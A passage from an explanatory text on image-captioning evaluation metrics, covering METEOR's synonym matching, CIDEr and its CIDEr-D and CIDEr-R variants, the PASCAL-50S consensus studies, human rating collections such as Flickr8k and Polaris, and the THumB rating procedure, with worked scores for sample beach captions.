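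METEOR's content weighting fixes one of BLEU's odd results. In "a brown dog runs across the wet sand", changing "a" to "one" and changing "sand" to "street" both gave a BLEU-4 of 0.84. METEOR 1.5 gives a content word three times the weight of a function word. If "one" is on the list of function words, the harmless change lowers F_mean to 0.95 and the harmful one lowers it to 0.85. But changing "dog" to "cat" still lowers the score exactly as much as changing "runs" to "sprints", unless WordNet or the paraphrase table links the two verbs.

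METEOR adds up the matches, words and chunks over the whole test set before it computes precision, recall and the penalty. The COCO code uses a version of the METEOR program modified to do this properly. METEOR's overall score is pooled, like BLEU's, while ROUGE-L's is an average over captions.

### How far synonyms reach

METEOR is the only score on the COCO server that can match "runs" with "running", since the others use neither stems nor synonyms. In Banerjee and Lavie's sentence-level test on Arabic, the correlation with human ratings rose modestly, from 0.312 with exact matches to 0.329 with stems and 0.347 with synonyms.

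METEOR's synonym matcher gives no credit for the two most important nouns in the puppy caption, because it only matches words in the same WordNet synonym set. WordNet links "puppy" to "dog" and "beach" to "shore" through other relations. The *puppy* entry in HyperDic, an online WordNet browser, defines a puppy as "a young dog" and lists "dog" as a broader term. The *beach* entry in Visual Thesaurus, which also draws on WordNet, lists a beach as part of a shore.

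People who describe the same picture often choose a broader or narrower word, as the writer who called Elliott and Keller's cat "an animal" did, or name a part of the scene instead of the whole. A dictionary of synonyms covers few of these differences. The paraphrase table might cover some, if translators used both words for the same foreign phrase.

Better matching wouldn't be enough to put the puppy caption ahead of the wrong one either. If METEOR matched "puppy" with "dog" and "shore" with "beach", and otherwise used exact matches and the 2005 formula, the puppy caption would have four matches in three chunks against the second reference and score 0.45. The wrong caption would still score 0.76.

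Synonym matching can also be too generous, because METEOR matches two words if any of their meanings share a synonym set, whichever meanings they have in the sentence. Banerjee and Lavie call this "poor-man's synonymy detection". In Open English Wordnet, a successor to WordNet, "puppy" and "pup" share only one set, whose meaning is "an inexperienced young person". A caption with "puppy" would therefore match a reference with "pup" through a meaning unrelated to dogs. This match is harmless, but the same rule can pair words whose meanings differ in the context of the picture.

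### Recall of a reference is not recall of the image

A translation should carry over everything in the source sentence, so if a word in the reference has no counterpart in the output, some meaning is probably missing. This is why recall worked so well in Banerjee and Lavie's tests. In a reference caption, however, one person describes in about ten words a scene that could take a page to describe fully. Recall measures how much of what that person mentioned also appears in the candidate caption. No score computed from the references alone can directly measure how much of what is worth mentioning in the image the candidate covers.

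An accurate caption can cover little of a reference. In Elliott and Keller, judges gave full marks for accuracy to the caption "Football players gathering to contest something to collaborating officials". The reference beside it reads "A football player in red and white is holding both hands up". Even with stem matching, the caption covers only "football" and "player", two of the reference's 12 words. The caption's writer described the dispute with the officials, while the reference's writer described one player's shirt and gesture.

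Recall of a reference still gives some information about the image. COCO's caption writers were told to describe the important parts of the scene, so a caption should probably include an object that several of them mention. But writers name some things much less consistently than others, and adding references doesn't change that. Chen and colleagues measured the precision and recall of individual words in one human caption, using up to four others as references. With fewer references, precision fell but recall didn't change. This makes sense because an extra reference may contain more of the candidate's words but doesn't add any words to the candidate.

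Chen and colleagues measured recall over all the references together, as ROUGE-N does. ROUGE-L and METEOR instead take the best result from any single reference, so their recall is a weaker check on omissions. In the surfer example, the candidate copies the only reference that doesn't mention the surfer, so its ROUGE-L score is 1 and its 2005 METEOR score is nearly 1. Its ROUGE-1 score would be lower, because the other four references would add unmatched words to the denominator.

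Banerjee and Lavie write that METEOR uses multiple references "in a weak way" because recall has to be measured against a single reference. Vedantam and colleagues say that taking the maximum score over the references limits what METEOR can gain from a large set, while its flexible matching helps most when there are few. Scores for human captions on COCO loosely fit the first point. Going from five references to 40 raises their METEOR by 33% and their ROUGE-L by 29%, while their BLEU-4 more than doubles. BLEU can count matching fragments from all 40 references, whereas METEOR's score depends on the single best-matching reference.

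The heavy weight on recall also makes additions cheap. Compare two changes to the shorter beach reference, scored with the 2005 formula and exact matches:

- "a dog is running on the beach with a red ball" gets a METEOR of 0.94 and a ROUGE-L of 0.81.
- "a dog is running" gets a METEOR of 0.59 and a ROUGE-L of 0.69.

If there is no ball in the picture, the first caption is false and the second is only incomplete, yet both metrics score the first higher. The invented ball lowers the METEOR score by only about 6%. METEOR gives 0.92 even to the two references strung together, which ROUGE-L scores at 0.74. A summariser with a 100-word limit has to leave something out to add something else, but a captioning system can keep adding plausible objects. Studies of human ratings could show whether people mind an invented object more than a missing one, but the weights in these formulas don't come from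 such studies of captions.

### Captions in other languages

METEOR did well in the early comparisons with human ratings of captions, but these used English, the language for which it has the most resources. Denkowski's manual lists full support for English, Arabic, Czech, French, German and Spanish, though only English has synonym matching. Another 11 languages, including Danish, Italian and Turkish, have exact and stem matching, and any other language has only exact matching by default.

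METEOR's settings differ even among the languages it fully supports. Recall has a weight of 0.95 in German and 0.65 in Spanish, and the exponent of the penalty is 1.0 in German and 0.2 in English. Because German and English scores are calculated with different settings, comparing a score of 0.30 in each language is little help in judging which captions are better.

Denkowski and Lavie point out that most of the world's more than 7,000 languages lack the resources for advanced scores. They partly solve this by building a paraphrase table and a list of function words from translated text, and combining them with one set of parameters tuned on over 100,000 human judgements covering eight translation directions. On Russian translations, which they excluded from tuning, this version reached a Kendall's tau of 0.128 with human rankings of individual sentences, against 0.068 for BLEU. This method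 still requires a large collection of text translated into the target language. ROUGE-L requires only a way to split sentences into words, so researchers can use it for nearly any language, but in a language with many word endings it will miss every match where the ending differs.

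## CIDEr: how close the caption is to what most people say

Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write about an image, which they call the *consensus*. CIDEr averages the caption's similarity to each of the references. ROUGE-L and METEOR use only the reference that matches best, so a caption can score well on them by resembling one unusual reference.

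Earlier studies had asked people for separate ratings of grammar, accuracy and coverage, which were hard to combine into one number. Vedantam and colleagues expected a caption's resemblance to human captions to reflect all three. People who describe a picture mostly write grammatical, accurate sentences about the main things in it, so a caption that resembles theirs probably has the same qualities.

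But Vedantam and colleagues warn that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." When they showed people an image with two captions and asked which was better, people often preferred the longer one, even if the other was closer to what most people had written. CIDEr is designed to reward the human-like caption, which they describe as one that sounds as if a person wrote it.

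### How the score works

CIDEr first reduces each word to its stem, so "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish". It then gives every n-gram in a caption a weight, using a method from document search called *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency). An n-gram gets a high weight if it is frequent in the caption but rare in the rest of the collection. With h_k again counting how often the n-gram k occurs, its weight in the reference s_ij is

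$$g_k(s_{ij}) = \frac{h_k(s_{ij})}{\sum_l h_l(s_{ij})}\ \ln\frac{|I|}{\sum_{p}\min\left(1,\ \sum_q h_k(s_{pq})\right)}$$

The first factor is the n-gram's share of the caption. In the second, |I| is the number of images in the test collection, and the sum below it is the n-gram's *document frequency*, the number of images with at least one reference that contains it. An n-gram that appears in at least one reference for every image has a weight of ln 1, or 0. The candidate's n-grams get their weights the same way.

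For each length n from one to four, the weights form a vector gⁿ with one entry per n-gram. CIDEr measures how similar two captions are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors have the same proportions and 0 if the captions share no n-gram with a weight above zero. The score for length n is the average cosine over the m references:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c_i, S_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c_i)\cdot g^n(s_{ij})}{\lVert g^n(c_i)\rVert\ \lVert g^n(s_{ij})\rVert}$$

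The cosine reflects both precision and recall. An extra n-gram makes the candidate's vector longer without adding to the match, and a missing one leaves part of the reference's vector unmatched, so both lower the score.

CIDEr is the arithmetic mean of the scores for the four n-gram lengths, so unlike BLEU's geometric mean, it doesn't drop to zero when a caption has no matching 4-gram.

CIDEr measures consensus because it averages over the references. Averaging the cosines gives the same result as scaling every reference vector to length 1, averaging those vectors, and taking the dot product with the candidate's scaled vector. CIDEr therefore compares the candidate with a sort of average caption, in which an n-gram counts for more if more people used it.

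### The beach captions again

Suppose the beach photograph belongs to a collection of 1,000 images with these invented document frequencies:

| Word stems | Images with the word in a reference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 | 0 |
| the, on, is | 500 | 0.69 |
| street, one | 100 | 2.30 |
| brown, dog, run, beach, cat | 50 | 3.00 |
| across, along, wet, sand | 20 | 3.91 |
| puppy, shore | 10 | 4.61 |
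| sprint | 0, counted as 1 | 6.91 |

These weights leave out the first factor of the formula, which doesn't affect the cosines here. Only "a" is repeated within any of these captions, and dividing all the weights in one caption by the same number doesn't change a cosine.

The wrong caption, "a brown dog runs across the street", shares "brown", "dog", "run", "across" and "the" with the first reference, along with the weightless "a". Their single-word cosine is

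$$\frac{3\,(3.00)^2 + (3.91)^2 + (0.69)^2}{6.93 \times 8.56} \approx 0.72$$

where 6.93 and 8.56 are the lengths of the two vectors. With the second reference, the caption shares only "dog", "run" and "the", and the cosine is 0.50. The average is 0.61:

| Caption | Accurate? | First reference | Second reference | CIDEr-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a brown dog is running across the beach" | yes | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
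| "a brown dog runs across the street" | no | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| "a wet puppy sprints along the shore" | yes | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The first caption mixes the wordings of the two references and scores slightly higher than an exact copy of the first reference would. The copy would have a cosine of 1 with the first reference but only 0.40 with the second, for an average of 0.70. ROUGE-L, by contrast, gives the maximum score to a copy of any one reference. CIDEr's averaging also helps with the surfer who appears in four of five references. A candidate that copies the fifth perfectly matches only that one, so its CIDEr score falls well short of the maximum.

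Including longer n-grams reverses the order of the top two captions. If all n-grams of two or more words are equally rare, the full CIDEr score is 0.42 for the wrong caption and 0.37 for the accurate one above it. The wrong caption benefits from sharing six consecutive words with the first reference.

The puppy caption scores half as much as the wrong caption on BLEU-1, but only about a seventh as much on CIDEr-1. CIDEr-1 sensibly gives almost no weight to matches on "a" and "the", but 97% of the wrong caption's match with the first reference comes from the accidental match on "wet". TF-IDF gives "wet" a high weight because few captions contain it, whether or not it matters in this picture. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) similarly criticizes the weighting for sometimes emphasizing unimportant details.

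### Words that no reference contains

The puppy caption also loses points for "sprints", which no reference in the collection contains. The formula would divide by zero for such a word, so the code in *Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation* treats it as if it occurred with one image, which gives it the highest possible weight. The word can't match anything, but it still makes the candidate's vector longer. In the puppy caption, "sprint" accounts for 39% of the vector's squared length.

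The edits that exposed BLEU's faults show how much this matters. Suppose "a brown dog runs across the wet sand" is the only reference for the photograph, and the candidate changes one word of it:

| Change | Still accurate? | CIDEr-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "a" to "one" | yes | 0.97 |
| "dog" to "cat" | no | 0.88 |
| "sand" to "street" | no | 0.85 |
| "runs" to "sprints" | yes | 0.71 |

TF-IDF corrects one of BLEU's mistakes, since changing "a" to "one" now lowers the score much less than moving the dog to a street. However, CIDEr can penalize an unusual but correct word more than a common but false one. Using "sprints" lowers the score more than changing the dog to a cat, because "cat" is fairly common in the collection and "sprints" never occurs. A misspelled word would lower the score just as much as "sprints".

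### The rest of the collection affects the score

*Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* (2022) points out that a candidate's CIDEr score depends on all the references in the collection, not only its own. In the collection of 1,000 images, the two-word caption "a dog" has a CIDEr-1 of 0.46 for the beach photograph. If the same photograph and its references were part of a collection of dog pictures, with "dog" in at least one reference for every image, the word's weight would be zero and the same caption would score zero.

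This dependence on the collection makes some sense, because the word "dog" doesn't help tell one dog picture from another. But it means that CIDEr scores from two collections aren't comparable, and that even scoring a subset of the same images changes each caption's score.

If the collection has only one image, every n-gram in the references occurs in the references for all the images, so all the weights are zero. Vedantam notes on the original code's page that the score is then also zero, and recommends using stored document frequencies from the COCO validation images when scoring only one or a few images. The audio captioning code in aac-metrics' *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.cider_d* stops with an error if it receives fewer than two candidates.

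Stored frequencies also keep the weights the same from one test to the next, but they reflect how people describe everyday photographs. In a collection of satellite images, a word that appears in nearly every caption could still get a high weight because it is rare in COCO.

### CIDEr-D, the version in use

The original CIDEr is easy to exploit because its cosine compares the proportions of words and phrases in two captions and ignores the captions' lengths. Adding "dog runs" to the end of the wrong beach caption gives "a brown dog runs across the street dog runs". This is worse English and no more accurate, but its CIDEr-1 rises from 0.61 to 0.69 because both references contain "dog" and a form of "run".

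Vedantam and colleagues call this *gaming* a metric, meaning that sentences score highly although people would judge them poor. They designed CIDEr-D to prevent it:

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c_i, S_i) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{\left(l(c_i)-l(s_{ij})\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}}\ \frac{\min\left(g^n(c_i),\,g^n(s_{ij})\right)\cdot g^n(s_{ij})}{\lVert g^n(c_i)\rVert\ \lVert g^n(s_{ij})\rVert}$$

Here l is the length of a caption in words and σ is 6. As before, the final score is the average of the scores for n from one to four.

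The exponential is a *Gaussian penalty*, which follows a bell curve and lowers the score when the candidate and the reference differ in length. A difference of one word multiplies the similarity by 0.99, three words by 0.88, six by 0.61 and twelve by 0.14. The penalty applies separately to each reference and is the same whether the caption is too short or too long.

With only a length penalty, a system could still pad a short caption with repeated words until it reached the right length. The minimum in the formula prevents this by clipping the counts, much as BLEU does, so repeated words don't add to the match but still make the candidate's vector longer. With clipping, the caption that ends in "dog runs" would have a CIDEr-1 of 0.42 instead of 0.69, even before the length penalty.

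Clipping works this way only because the code differs slightly from the printed formula. In the formula, g contains each n-gram's share of the caption. Writing a caption out twice leaves the shares of its words unchanged, so taking the minimum would have no effect on the single-word score. *Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation* uses raw counts instead. When an exact copy of a reference is written out twice, its single-word similarity to that reference therefore halves, and the length penalty lowers it further.

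CIDEr-D also drops stemming so that a caption has to use the right form of a word. But harmless variations, such as "runs" for "running", no longer match.

The factor of 10 was meant to bring the scores closer to those of other metrics, but it makes them easy to misread because the maximum is 10, not 1. Under the assumptions above, and with the same weight for "runs" and "running", the wrong caption gets a CIDEr-D score of 3.9, the accurate caption that mixes the two references gets 3.1, and the puppy caption gets 0.2. Scores on real collections are usually much lower. The human captions on COCO that scored 0.854 against five references had an average similarity, after the length penalty, of only about 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1.

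Many papers multiply the result by another 100. Sarto and colleagues report 87.6 for human captions on COCO and 146.0 for BLIP-2, a captioning model. The maximum on this scale is 1,000, so these scores are not percentages.

The names are also confusing. The COCO server computes CIDEr-D, as Chen and colleagues explain, but *Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation* labels the result "CIDEr". A COCO score reported as "CIDEr" is therefore usually CIDEr-D. *Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* reports that some papers on audio captions don't specify the version.

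Choosing between the original CIDEr and CIDEr-D has little effect on how ordinary captions rank. Vedantam and colleagues found a Spearman's rho of 0.94 between the two versions. They also ranked the 48 human descriptions of the man fishing from a canoe, using single words only. Both versions put plain sentences such as "A man fishing in a canoe on a lake" near the top. The original ranked "A lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake" last and the garbled "A man is rowing a man in a river" second to last, and CIDEr-D reversed the two. An accurate description in unusual words can therefore rank about as low as a false one.

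### CIDEr-R and longer references

CIDEr-D's length penalty suits COCO, where references average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2. Oliveira dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, worked with Portuguese descriptions that people posted on Instagram for readers with visual impairments. Each image has only one description, and the descriptions average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8. CIDEr-D cuts a candidate's score to a quarter if it is ten words shorter than a 38-word reference, although a good summary might easily be that short.

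CIDEr-R makes the length penalty depend on the length of the reference:

$$Pen_L = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(l(c_i)-l(s_{ij})\right)^2}{l(s_{ij})^2}\right)$$

For a reference of about 8.5 words, this equals CIDEr-D's penalty. For the 38-word reference, the same ten-word gap gives 0.93 instead of 0.25.

A second penalty covers repetition. Each distinct word in the candidate gets a factor. If the word also occurs in the reference, the factor is 1 divided by one plus the difference between the two counts. If it occurs only in the candidate, the factor is 1 divided by its count there. Multiplying the factors and taking the root that corresponds to the candidate's length gives Pen_R. For "a brown dog runs across the street dog runs" and the first beach reference, "dog" and "runs" each contribute a factor of 1/2, so Pen_R is the ninth root of 1/4, or 0.86. CIDEr-R multiplies the similarity by

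$$Pen_R^{\,0.8}\cdot Pen_L^{\,0.2}$$

The exponents come from a random search, and they make repetition matter much more than length.

Oliveira dos Santos and colleagues built 15 test cases to expose the metrics' weaknesses, each with one reference, a correct candidate and an incorrect one. In one case, the reference describes a bird on a cow's back, with a dog and another bird nearby. With scores multiplied by 100, CIDEr-D gives 12.5 to the correct candidate, "A cow and a dog on a street", and 201.1 to the incorrect one, a garbled sentence of about the same length as the reference that begins "A bird sitting on the on on on cat". CIDEr-R gives them 133.2 and 129.6, ranking the correct candidate only slightly higher.

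CIDEr-R ranked the correct candidate first in four of the 15 cases and CIDEr-D in one, while SPICE, which compares objects and relations, did so in 11. The cases are too few and too deliberately difficult to estimate how often each metric fails in practice, but they do show that CIDEr can still score a wrong caption above an accurate one even with better penalties. When the reference describes a young girl preparing to blow out her candle, both versions of CIDEr give 537.4 to the caption that replaces "girl" with "dog" and 452.3 to the accurate one that replaces "preparing" with "about".

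### Asking people which sentence is more similar

To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues needed human judgements of consensus rather than quality. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk three sentences and asked "Which of the two sentences, B or C, is more similar to A?" A was a reference, and B and C were candidates for the same image. The workers did not see the image, and the instructions neither defined "similar" nor mentioned that the sentences described a picture. Some workers said they had imagined the scene to help them choose.

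Three workers judged each such *triplet*, and the majority chose the winner. Vedantam and colleagues repeated the question with every other reference as sentence A, and the candidate that won more triplets won the pair. With 48 references, each result rests on 144 judgements. A metric gets the pair right if it scores the winner higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

Vedantam and colleagues argue that choosing between two sentences is easier and more objective than rating similarity from one to five. But the workers compared B and C only with another sentence, not with the picture. A false caption with typical wording or content can therefore beat an accurate one that mentions something few of the reference writers noticed. Later descriptions of these data sometimes miss this distinction. Sarto and colleagues, for example, write that the judges decided which caption "better describes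 the image".

Existing collections had at most five references per image, which Vedantam and colleagues considered too few to show what most people would write. They collected 50 for each image in two new sets:

- PASCAL-50S has 1,000 photographs from an earlier collection. Its references come from 683 writers and average 8.8 words.
- ABSTRACT-50S has 500 scenes made from clip art, many of them with two children called Mike and Jenny. Its references come from 465 writers and average 10.6 words.

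The instructions were to describe the main aspects of the scene in a way that other people were also likely to. One example of unacceptable work, which listed the position of each person and the dog on a couch, was marked as too literal and probably not how others would describe the scene. These rules probably produced more agreement among the writers than free descriptions would have, but some variety remained. For one clip-art scene, one writer said which child was holding which ball, while another wrote "Mike is sad that Jenny is leaving in five days."

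### How often CIDEr agreed with the workers

Vedantam and colleagues set aside two references per image, leaving 48, and formed 1,000 caption pairs of each of four kinds for PASCAL-50S. A pair had two human captions for the same image, one human caption for the image and one for a different image, a human and a machine caption, or two machine captions. The machine captions came from five systems published between 2010 and 2013, including *Baby Talk*. ABSTRACT-50S had 200 pairs of each of the two kinds without machine captions.

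With 48 references, CIDEr agreed with the workers on 84% of the pairs in each set. The results by kind of pair, in per cent, were:

| Pair | BLEU-4 | ROUGE | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-50S: two human captions, both for the image | 64.8 | 66.3 | 65.2 | 71.8 |
| PASCAL-50S: two human captions, one for another image | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| PASCAL-50S: human and machine | 93.8 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 92.1 |
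| PASCAL-50S: two machine captions | 63.6 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 72.2 |
| ABSTRACT-50S: two human captions, both for the scene | 65.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| ABSTRACT-50S: two human captions, one for another scene | 93.0 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 |

ROUGE here is ROUGE-L for PASCAL-50S and ROUGE-1 for ABSTRACT-50S, whichever version did best.

The overall figure of 84% combines very easy comparisons with hard ones. Every metric can identify a caption that belongs to a different photograph. When both captions describe the right image and come from the same kind of source, CIDEr is right about 72% of the time, well above chance. On PASCAL-50S, it leads the other metrics on these pairs by 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points. Vedantam and colleagues call these comparisons challenging and take the result as a sign that CIDEr will keep performing well as captioning systems improve. The evidence is weaker on ABSTRACT-50S,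 where CIDEr ties with ROUGE on these pairs and leads METEOR by only two percentage points, or four pairs.

CIDEr did worst of the four metrics on pairs with one human and one machine caption, disagreeing with the workers on 7.9% of them, compared with 3.6% for METEOR. This may be because people used rarer words than the machines did, and CIDEr counts unmatched rare words most heavily. Vedantam and colleagues say only that these pairs are easy and that all the metrics do well on them. CIDEr still leads METEOR by about two points when averaged over all four kinds of pair in PASCAL-50S.

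Vedantam and colleagues also tested which parts of CIDEr matter. Its accuracy fell considerably when they gave all n-grams the same IDF weight, but only slightly when they used the best match among the references instead of the average.

These results are for the original CIDEr, not CIDEr-D. Oliveira dos Santos and colleagues later tested CIDEr-D and CIDEr-R on PASCAL-50S and found them about equally accurate overall. With a single reference, CIDEr-R was 1.2 percentage points more accurate on pairs of machine captions.

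To find out how much room for improvement remained, Vedantam and colleagues split the 48 references in half and used the workers' choices on one half as the correct answers. On PASCAL-50S, the workers' choices on the other half predicted these answers with 90% accuracy, while CIDEr, using the same second half, reached 82%. On ABSTRACT-50S, the figures were 83% for the workers and 82% for CIDEr. The workers' figures combine 24 triplets with three judgements each, so a single person would probably do worse. Since the workers reached only 83% on ABSTRACT-50S, many of its clip-art pairs seem to have had no clear consensus, in which case no metric could have done much better.

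CIDEr came close to the workers' ranking of whole systems too. Vedantam and colleagues compared all five captioning systems with one another on 100 images, using 20 references per image, and counted how often each system won. The workers' counts and CIDEr's had an ordinary correlation of 0.98, though this figure is not very informative with only five systems. Both rankings put Midge first and *Baby Talk* second, and they differed only in the order of two versions of one method.

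### How many references it takes

Before collecting the two sets, Vedantam and colleagues ran a pilot with 50 images, 179 pairs of captions and up to 100 references per image. ROUGE-1's agreement with the workers rose from 0.63 with one reference to 0.77 with five. The gains for ROUGE-1 and the single-word version of CIDEr began to level off at about 50 references, so the new sets have 50 per image.

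BLEU-1 became more accurate at first as Vedantam and colleagues added references, but then became less accurate. BLEU accepts a match with any reference, and they suggest that a larger set makes a candidate more likely to match a poor one. With enough references, almost any common word also appears in at least one of them, so BLEU-1 is less able to distinguish between captions.

If the document frequencies stay fixed, CIDEr's average similarity estimates how similar the candidate would be to a caption by a randomly chosen writer. More references don't systematically raise or lower this estimate, but make it more precise. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of references, so it is about a third as large with 48 references as with five.

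CIDEr's advantage is uncertain with only five references. It did better than METEOR on ABSTRACT-50S but worse on PASCAL-50S, where METEOR is also slightly ahead in Sarto and colleagues' 2025 comparison. Vedantam and colleagues call the overall improvement substantial because CIDEr reached 84% on PASCAL-50S with 48 references, while BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 reached only 76% and 74% with five. Part of that gain comes from having almost ten times as many references, which most collections don't provide.

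### Does the human-like caption win when people choose the better one?

Vedantam and colleagues also collected quality judgements for the PASCAL-50S pairs. This time workers saw the image and two captions, without a reference, and picked the better description. Eleven people judged each pair. With five references, METEOR matched their choices on 79.5% of pairs, ROUGE-L on 75.6% and BLEU-4 on 74.75%.

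Vedantam and colleagues compare these figures with CIDEr's 84% and conclude that their whole method, including the new question and the larger reference sets, makes automatic evaluation more accurate. But the 84% is for a different question and 48 references. The comparison shows that CIDEr predicts consensus better than the older metrics predict preference, possibly because consensus is easier to predict from references. It doesn't show which metric best identifies the caption people prefer.

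In their paper, they also compared the metrics with human ratings of captions for images from Flickr8K, a collection by Hodosh and colleagues. Spearman's rho was 0.58 for CIDEr and 0.56 for METEOR.

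## What people are asked when they judge a caption

For the caption pairs in PASCAL-50S, Vedantam and colleagues asked people which caption was more similar to a reference, and separately which one described the picture better. Researchers call the answers to either question "human judgement", although they measure different things. The term covers at least six qualities:

- *Correctness* is whether what the caption states is true of the picture.
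- *Thoroughness* is how much of the important content it covers.
- *Fluency* is how well it reads, whatever the picture shows.
- *Preference* is which of two captions a person would choose.
- *Likeness* is how closely it resembles captions that other people wrote.
- *Usefulness* is whether it gives a particular reader what they need.

For the beach photograph, "a dog" is correct but far from thorough. The caption that puts the dog in a street is fluent and close to the references, but false. The puppy caption is correct, though much less like the references. How useful these captions are depends on the reader. Someone looking for a lost dog would want to know about its markings and collar, which none of the three mentions.

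If satisfaction means that a caption serves its reader, it is closest to usefulness. Measuring it requires a reader who needs the caption for some purpose, and if the caption has to replace the picture, that reader should be unable to see the picture. In the large collections of ratings, the judges usually see the picture and have no purpose beyond the rating task.

### The main collections of ratings

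Apart from PASCAL-50S, researchers mostly test metrics on six collections. The counts below come from Berger and colleagues and from an audit of the collections by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*

| Collection | Who judged | Scale | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | three experts per caption | 1 to 4 | 5,822, all by people |
| Flickr8k-CF | at least three crowd workers per caption | yes or no | 47,830, all by people |
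| Composite | crowd workers | 1 to 5 | about 12,000, by people and machines |
| Polaris | about three annotators per caption on average | 1 to 5 | outputs of ten models, with 131,020 ratings |
| Nebula | annotators, with only their average stored | five levels | about 30,000 for training and testing, mostly by machines |
| Spica | between two and three annotators per caption on average | five levels | about 113,000 for training and testing, mostly by machines |

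Hodosh and colleagues' two Flickr8k collections measure correctness. People wrote the captions for photographs, and retrieval systems then matched the captions with images, often the wrong ones. The experts gave a caption a 4 if it had no errors and everything in it appeared in the picture, and a 1 if it was unrelated. By that rule, "a dog" should get a 4 for the beach photograph. The crowd workers saw ten captions below each picture and selected all that could describe it. Their instructions allowed mistakes in minor details and did not require a caption to cover everything in the picture.

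People wrote all the captions rated in Flickr8k, so nearly all of them are fluent. A metric can therefore agree well with the ratings and still handle the typical mistakes of captioning models badly.

Composite has separate ratings for correctness and thoroughness, but studies of metrics generally use only the correctness rating, as Berger and colleagues do. The instructions for that rating are somewhat confusing because they tie higher marks to precision but define the five levels by how relevant the caption is to the image. An accurate caption about a minor detail could get a 5 from one person and a 3 from another.

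Polaris combines fluency, relevance and descriptiveness in a single rating. Annotators were asked to add points for objects that appear in the picture and deduct points for irrelevant words. Their instructions recommended a 3 out of 5 for an example caption that correctly describes a man in a helmet on a skateboard but adds a dog that isn't there. An accurate caption with little detail might also get a 3, as might a detailed one with poor grammar, so a reader can't tell from the rating which fault the annotator noticed.

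Nebula extends Polaris to about three times as many images, according to Sarto and colleagues, and Spica is larger still. But Zhang and colleagues found that the Spica test set includes the individual ratings behind the averages in the Nebula test set, so a metric's good results on both count largely as one result. Some rated captions also appear in another collection's training set, which matters for metrics that learn from ratings.

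People can also correct a caption instead of rating it. The Reformulations collection, which Berger and colleagues include in their tests, has 5,208 pairs of a machine caption and a person's revision of it. The person changed nothing in 864 of them. For the rest, a metric should score the revised caption higher than the original. Corrections avoid the problem of interpreting a rating such as 3 on a scale, but they don't show how much the original mistake would have mattered to a reader.

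### THumB: separate marks for accuracy and coverage

In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) designed a procedure called THumB for rating a caption's correctness and thoroughness separately. They used 500 COCO images with five captions each, one written by a person and four generated by captioning models published between 2018 and 2021.

Raters give each caption a mark from 1 to 5 for precision (how accurate it is) and another for recall (how much of the important information in the picture it covers). They judge both against the picture, whereas the precision and recall in BLEU or ROUGE are measured against the references. To judge recall, the raters found it useful to ask what image the caption would lead them to imagine. A caption that fits many very different pictures has low recall.

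The raters average the two marks and then deduct points for three kinds of fault:

- Fluency costs 0.1 for a slip that a grammar checker could fix, and 0.5 or more for a broken or ambiguous sentence.
- Conciseness costs 0.5 if the caption describes every detail at tedious length.
- Inclusive language costs 0.5 for a subjective remark about someone's appearance, and 2 for something worse.

Raters penalize each mistake only once. If a caption calls an otter a dog, they lower its precision score, then judge recall as if the word were correct. For a picture of an otter with two frisbees, "a dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" gets 3 for precision and 5 for recall, an average of 4. The true but useless "there is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall, an average of 3. On Flickr8k-Expert, where only errors count, the useless caption would deserve the higher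 mark.

Four of the researchers rated all the captions without knowing which system had produced each one. One person marked the captions for an image, and another checked the marks and changed them where necessary. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall. These values are high, but the checker could see the original marks, so two people working independently would probably agree less.

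The human captions did best on both precision and recall:

| Captions by | Precision | Recall | Total | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 26.2 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 33.3 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 32.3 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 31.6 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 28.4 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

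BLEU and CIDEr rank the four models in the same order as the raters did, but BLEU ranks the human captions last and CIDEr ranks them second to last. On the public COCO leaderboard, which uses CIDEr, human captions ranked about 250th.

For a picture of a burst fire hydrant, one model wrote "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" and another wrote the same sentence with "spraying" instead of "spewing". Judges gave both captions 5 for precision but 3 for recall, because neither mentions the rainbow in the spray. They gave the human caption, which does mention it, 5 for both. CIDEr scored the human caption lowest, at 120.5, and gave the machine captions 139.2 and 205.2, a difference of 66 points for one changed verb.

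The models' captions often left out whatever was unusual about a picture. When a tennis player was celebrating in front of a crowd, all four models described a man holding a racket on a tennis court. They described a man dressing a dummy as two men standing together. Fluency hardly distinguished the captions, since the average deduction for it was 0.01 points.

### Why CLIPScore agreed better with the raters

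*CLIPScore* is a *reference-free metric*, meaning it compares the caption directly with the image. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, to turn the image and the caption into two vectors, then measures the cosine of the angle between them. A variant, RefCLIPScore, also compares the caption with the references.

Kasai and colleagues calculated ordinary correlations between each metric's scores and the marks for individual captions. To find out what the image contributes, they also tested RefCLIPScore without its image part:

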